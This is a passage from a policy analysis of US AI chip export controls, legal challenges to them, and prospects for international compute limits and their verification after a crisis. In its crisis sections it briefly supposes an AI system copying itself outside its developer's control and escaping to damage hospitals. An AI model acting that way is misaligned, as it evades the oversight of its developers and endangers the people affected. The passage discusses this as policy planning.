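This matters less for BIS than for most agencies. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export rules from the usual grounds for judicial review, as well as from the comment procedure. A company challenging a rule would probably have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that another reading of the law is better.

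The rule on rented chips may still be vulnerable in court because, as WilmerHale notes, it departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that an agency's view deserves more respect if it has stayed the same. But the AI Overwatch Act also restricts remote access by Chinese companies, so Congress could remove much of the doubt within weeks by passing the defence bill.

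A new office that licensed AI models would not have BIS's exemption unless Congress gave it one. If its statute said only that "dangerous" models needed a licence, developers could dispute the word's meaning in court. A precise compute threshold would be easier to defend but would soon be out of date. Congress could avoid both problems by setting an initial threshold and expressly allowing the office to change it.

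Reporting rules can be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits what a government can make companies say. Courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about a product or service. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. The court thought this forced them to express opinions on disputed subjects.

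California's SB 53 requires developers to publish accounts of which catastrophes a model might cause and how well they have prevented them. These accounts are closer to opinion than a count of the chips in a data centre is, so a developer could try X's argument against the law. The state could reply that they are technical judgements about the company's own product rather than political views. Confidential reports of chip numbers and security incidents would be easier to defend than these published accounts.

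Courts are also slow. The appeals court ruled about two years after California's governor signed the social media law. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs about a year after the first of them took effect, and importers paid them in the meantime. Litigation is therefore more likely to weaken or remove an emergency measure later than to stop it in its first weeks.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

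BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the buyer and the country. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The rule had few supporters. Chipmakers argued that sorting more than 100 countries into tiers could push some of them towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily rely on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected to "second-tier status" for some of its members (ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

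These were good reasons to revise the rule, but the administration dropped it without a replacement. The rule had also limited cloud companies' ability to help Chinese customers train AI models. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* warned in May 2025 that dropping it would again allow chips already owned by foreign data centres to be used for Chinese AI development.

Replacing the rule proved difficult. In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft that gave small orders quick approval but required foreign operators of the largest clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure. It withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The gap in the rules remained until the Nvidia scandal.

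The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule but restored part of it. One law firm titled its Legal 500 alert on the new rule *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule again restricts Chinese companies' cloud access, with a lower limit than the old rule set. Holland & Knight explain that it does not restore the worldwide licensing requirement and that it removes the old rule's control on exporting the weights of advanced models.

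An even quicker reversal came in autumn 2025. On 30 September, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed firms partly own, which made it harder to evade the list through a subsidiary. Six weeks later, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, BIS suspended the change for a year.

A president can undo an agency's rule about as quickly as the agency can issue it, and can decline to enforce it even faster. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI reporting on his first day in office. A statute protects reforms better, and The Business Times describes the chip bills as a way to stop future presidents from bargaining away export controls. However, a law can remain in force without having any effect. Congress has never repealed the 2007 law on ammonium nitrate, but the register it required still doesn't exist.

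### Will buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Laws that are hard to reverse can also preserve mistakes. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the annual defence law to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free".

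Congress did not loosen the law until January 2013, when it let the president move satellites back to ordinary export controls. The change took effect for most commercial satellites in 2014. It eased exports to other buyers but kept the ban on exports to China, which had been the law's original aim.

Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, now calls it a warning against the three chip bills. In a Townhall article advocating their removal from the defence bill, he argues that foreign customers will again turn to other suppliers and that Huawei is already benefiting. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

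That is fast growth, but Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. Suppose each one matched an H100, which is probably generous. Using BIS's performance measure, they would together equal about 250,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s:

572,000 × 15,800 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 250,000

OpenAI alone had enough power for about a million chips at the end of 2025. Huawei's output matters inside China but is not yet enough to supply the rest of the world as well.

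The satellite comparison also depends on customers being able to switch suppliers. European companies already knew how to build satellites in 1998 and only needed to replace some components, but China still lacks a working substitute for ASML's EUV machines.

American controls are only part of the reason for Huawei's growth. The Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry and has reportedly discouraged purchases from Nvidia, so it would probably have favoured Huawei even if the United States had allowed every sale. But the controls do give Huawei a larger protected market, and its sales there pay for the development of better chips.

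The comparison is stronger for customers outside China. A data-centre operator in Brazil or Malaysia must now wait for an American licence and may soon have to install tracking. It might choose Chinese chips in the 2030s if they are good enough and come with fewer conditions. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could likewise remove American parts from their machines to escape the MATCH Act, much as satellite makers did.

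The 1998 law was costly partly because it treated friendly buyers much like China and took more than fourteen years to change. Congress could reduce the same risk for chips by giving trusted buyers quick licences and requiring a review every few years. Otherwise, more of the world's computing power may come from chips that American officials cannot track or license.

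## Could rival states agree on compute limits after a crisis?

Switching to Chinese chips would be a less effective way to avoid American rules if China applied similar ones. That would take an international agreement. Governments have reached international agreements within months of a crisis, but the quick ones mostly required countries to share information, and agreements on limits took longer.

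### After Chernobyl and Lehman

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. The first requires a country to promptly tell its neighbours and the agency about an accident that could send radiation across a border. The second requires a country asked for help to say quickly whether it can give any, though it may refuse.

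Neither convention set safety standards for reactors or provided for inspections or penalties for failing to report an accident, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons was voluntary. Countries agreed to binding duties on reactor safety only in 1994, in a third treaty that relies on them to review each other's reports. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed strengthening that treaty, but in 2015 its members adopted only a non-binding declaration.

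| Agreement | Days after the shock | Strongest duty | Main weakness | Existing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions, 26 September 1986 | 153 | Report accidents that could affect other countries | No penalties | IAEA, founded 1957 |
| Financial Stability Board, 2 April 2009 | 199 | Submit to reviews by other members | Can't give orders | Financial Stability Forum, founded 1999 |
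| Basel III, 16 December 2010 | 822 | Banks must hold more capital | No legal force until each country adopts it | Basel Committee, founded 1974 |

For the last two, the count starts at the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers. All three relied on earlier work. The IAEA, for example, had published voluntary guidelines on reporting and assistance in 1984 and 1985, which its members could then turn into treaties.

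Basel III is the closest of the three to a compute limit, because it sets a number that each country enforces on its own companies. It raised the minimum shareholder equity a bank must hold from 2% to 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needed $7 billion instead of $2 billion. Countries had until 2019 to phase this in, more than ten years after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

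Countries have some reason to follow bank capital rules even if nobody is watching, because letting their banks run short of capital puts their own economies at risk. But a country that secretly ignored a compute limit might gain a military or economic lead, so rivals would want much better checks than bank regulators have.

### A draft treaty on compute

One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until they can do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

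Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could stay in use. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than about 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach the training limit:

16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

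10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

A single undeclared cluster is therefore not much use for breaking the limit, though a cheat could try to link several. Better algorithms are a bigger threat, because they would let developers do more with 10^24 operations each year. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is consistent with the limit but much harder to check, because a few researchers can work on an algorithm without a large cluster.

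Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit over time instead. A panel of experts could adjust it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. They would also set quotas on chip production and have the chips enforce a cap on operations, but they concede some of the hardware isn't ready.

### Could inspectors check it?

Inspectors would need to know whether a country had declared all its large data centres, whether the chips inside matched the declaration, and what those chips were doing. All the estimates in the table, except those in the first row, assume that the host country cooperates.

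| Check | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, intelligence | Usable now for big sites, weak for small or underground ones |
| Chips at declared sites | Serial numbers, random inspections, seals | Methods exist, but no international inspectorate does |
| Total chips in the country | Compare factory output with declarations | Possible once factories open their records |
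| Rough use of the chips | Power use, network traffic, staff interviews | Partly ready, but few trials against cheats |
| Exact use, without exposing secrets | Secure monitoring devices, repeating samples of the work | Needs years of development |
| Limits built into chips | New chip designs | About 2030 |

Small errors matter when counting a whole country's chips. If inspectors could account for 97% of the 572,000 chips that Huawei reportedly shipped in the first half of 2026, about 17,000 would be unaccounted for. That is more than Barnett's minimum for training a dangerous model, though Huawei's chips are weaker than the best American ones. Outside estimates of chip sales are far too rough to detect a gap of that size, so inspectors would need the factories' own records.

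Checking what the chips do is harder still. A developer could save sealed copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data it used. An inspector would then pick a short stretch of training at random and repeat it on a separate computer. If the result matches the next saved copy, the developer's record of that stretch is probably accurate. Repeating 1% of a 29-day run would take about seven hours on a cluster of the same size, which is a reasonable amount of computing time.

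But the separate computer would contain the model's weights, and both countries would have to trust it not to leak them. Two honest runs can also differ slightly, so some cheating could go unnoticed. The test also covers only the work the developer declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It finds that states could eventually combine them to check large-scale AI work, but that some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined cheats.

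A cruder check could start sooner. Training one large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while serving users can be done with much smaller groups. Inspectors could remove the fast connections between groups and seal the equipment, without seeing any model weights. This would work best against conventional pretraining. It would be less effective against reinforcement learning, where much of the computing time goes to having the model attempt problems, which small groups of chips can do separately.

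Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect missile sites at short notice and station inspectors outside one missile factory in each country. But those inspectors mainly had to count and measure missiles, whereas the most valuable secret in a data centre is what the machines contain. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. American developers would probably object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors.

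### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The current US-China talks are nowhere near an agreement on compute limits. At their Washington summit in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are almost identical, except that Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". In both statements, the sentence on the channel neither defines an incident nor sets a deadline for reporting one.

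Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later gave a fuller list of the dialogue's aims, which include sharing good practice on testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other directly of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These aims resemble the first Chernobyl convention more than Basel III, except that so far they are only a political promise.

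Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's account mentioned preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but no particular limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that promise to many more operations.

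Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new promise would work. A commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole. Another state would find it very hard to tell whether a human had made the decision.

No published part of these agreements limits compute. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi has less to lose from coordination, since a limit on both countries would stop the United States from pulling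 further ahead. If ChinaTalk is right that the gap is only six to seven months, an American president might find a joint limit more attractive than Trump's remarks suggest, because the United States would have a smaller lead to give up.

Military contacts are also growing, but slowly. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November. Disagreements within the American administration have held up a promised memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

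Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. Its four aims are human control, incident reporting, independent assessment and public benefit (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*). None of the four is a limit on compute. Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to an account of Politico's reporting in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. When Brown hosted the G20 leaders, however, their countries' banks were already failing.

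### What governments could prepare

Chatham House recommends drafting agreements now and adopting them when a crisis makes that possible. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had a draft ready years before enough countries agreed to it. Governments would settle the main duties and the wording in advance and decide later whether to bring them into force. The text would be divided into modules so that governments could pick the parts that suited the crisis.

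A compute agreement could have separate modules for reporting incidents, declaring chips and limiting training. After an accident with a model, governments might adopt the first within months and add the others once inspectors were ready. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol only partly supports this approach. It shows that a draft can gain political support years after it was proposed. But it amended a treaty that had been working since the 1980s, and no sudden disaster prompted it, so it doesn't show that rivals would adopt a draft in an emergency.

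Chatham House also proposes that governments agree on "red lines" that would set off a planned response. For example, if an AI system copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control, the developer might have to suspend it and the government might have to warn other countries within hours. Governments would write emergency powers into national law beforehand, with defined triggers and court review. Private channels between leaders, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, would let them explain what was happening before either side assumed an attack. The new AI incident channel could do this if both governments agree on when to use it.

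National AI safety institutes would get formal duties in a crisis, and their experts would form joint response teams. Chatham House thinks such teams are most feasible among allies that already share intelligence. The teams would help Britain and Japan respond together, but they wouldn't give American and Chinese experts a way to check each other's claims. China was not a founding member of the institutes' international network in 2024. Even allies have had trouble cooperating. This year the White House asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models first.

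### Would a crisis bring rivals together?

Whether rival states could agree on compute limits would depend a good deal on whom they blame for the crisis. Chernobyl was an accident, and its fallout crossed borders without helping either side in the Cold War. An AI system that escaped its developers and damaged hospitals in both the United States and China might similarly help neither country. If American officials thought that China had launched the attack deliberately, they would be more likely to retaliate than to negotiate. Investigators might need weeks to find out whether the damage was accidental or deliberate, and governments might still disagree, as they have about the origins of COVID-19.

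Even a shared threat may not be enough to get rival states to agree on compute limits. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as vital to global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

The Nvidia scandal was a crisis that sharpened the rivalry. The United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders still pledged more cooperation on AI, so chip controls don't rule out modest promises. A joint limit would require more trust, and China would have to accept the limit while American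 law kept it from buying the best chips.

Chip controls also make a future agreement harder to verify. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect that further American curbs would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy. American companies have sales records for their own chips, but foreign inspectors would need Beijing's help to count Huawei's.

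US export controls on chips give Washington something to trade. It could offer to sell China better chips if China declared its clusters and let inspectors count them. The chips could come with location checks installed. China might refuse, since its regulators have already accused Nvidia of possible backdoors. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of the best chips, a president who wanted to make that offer would have to wait for the ban to end or persuade Congress to change it.
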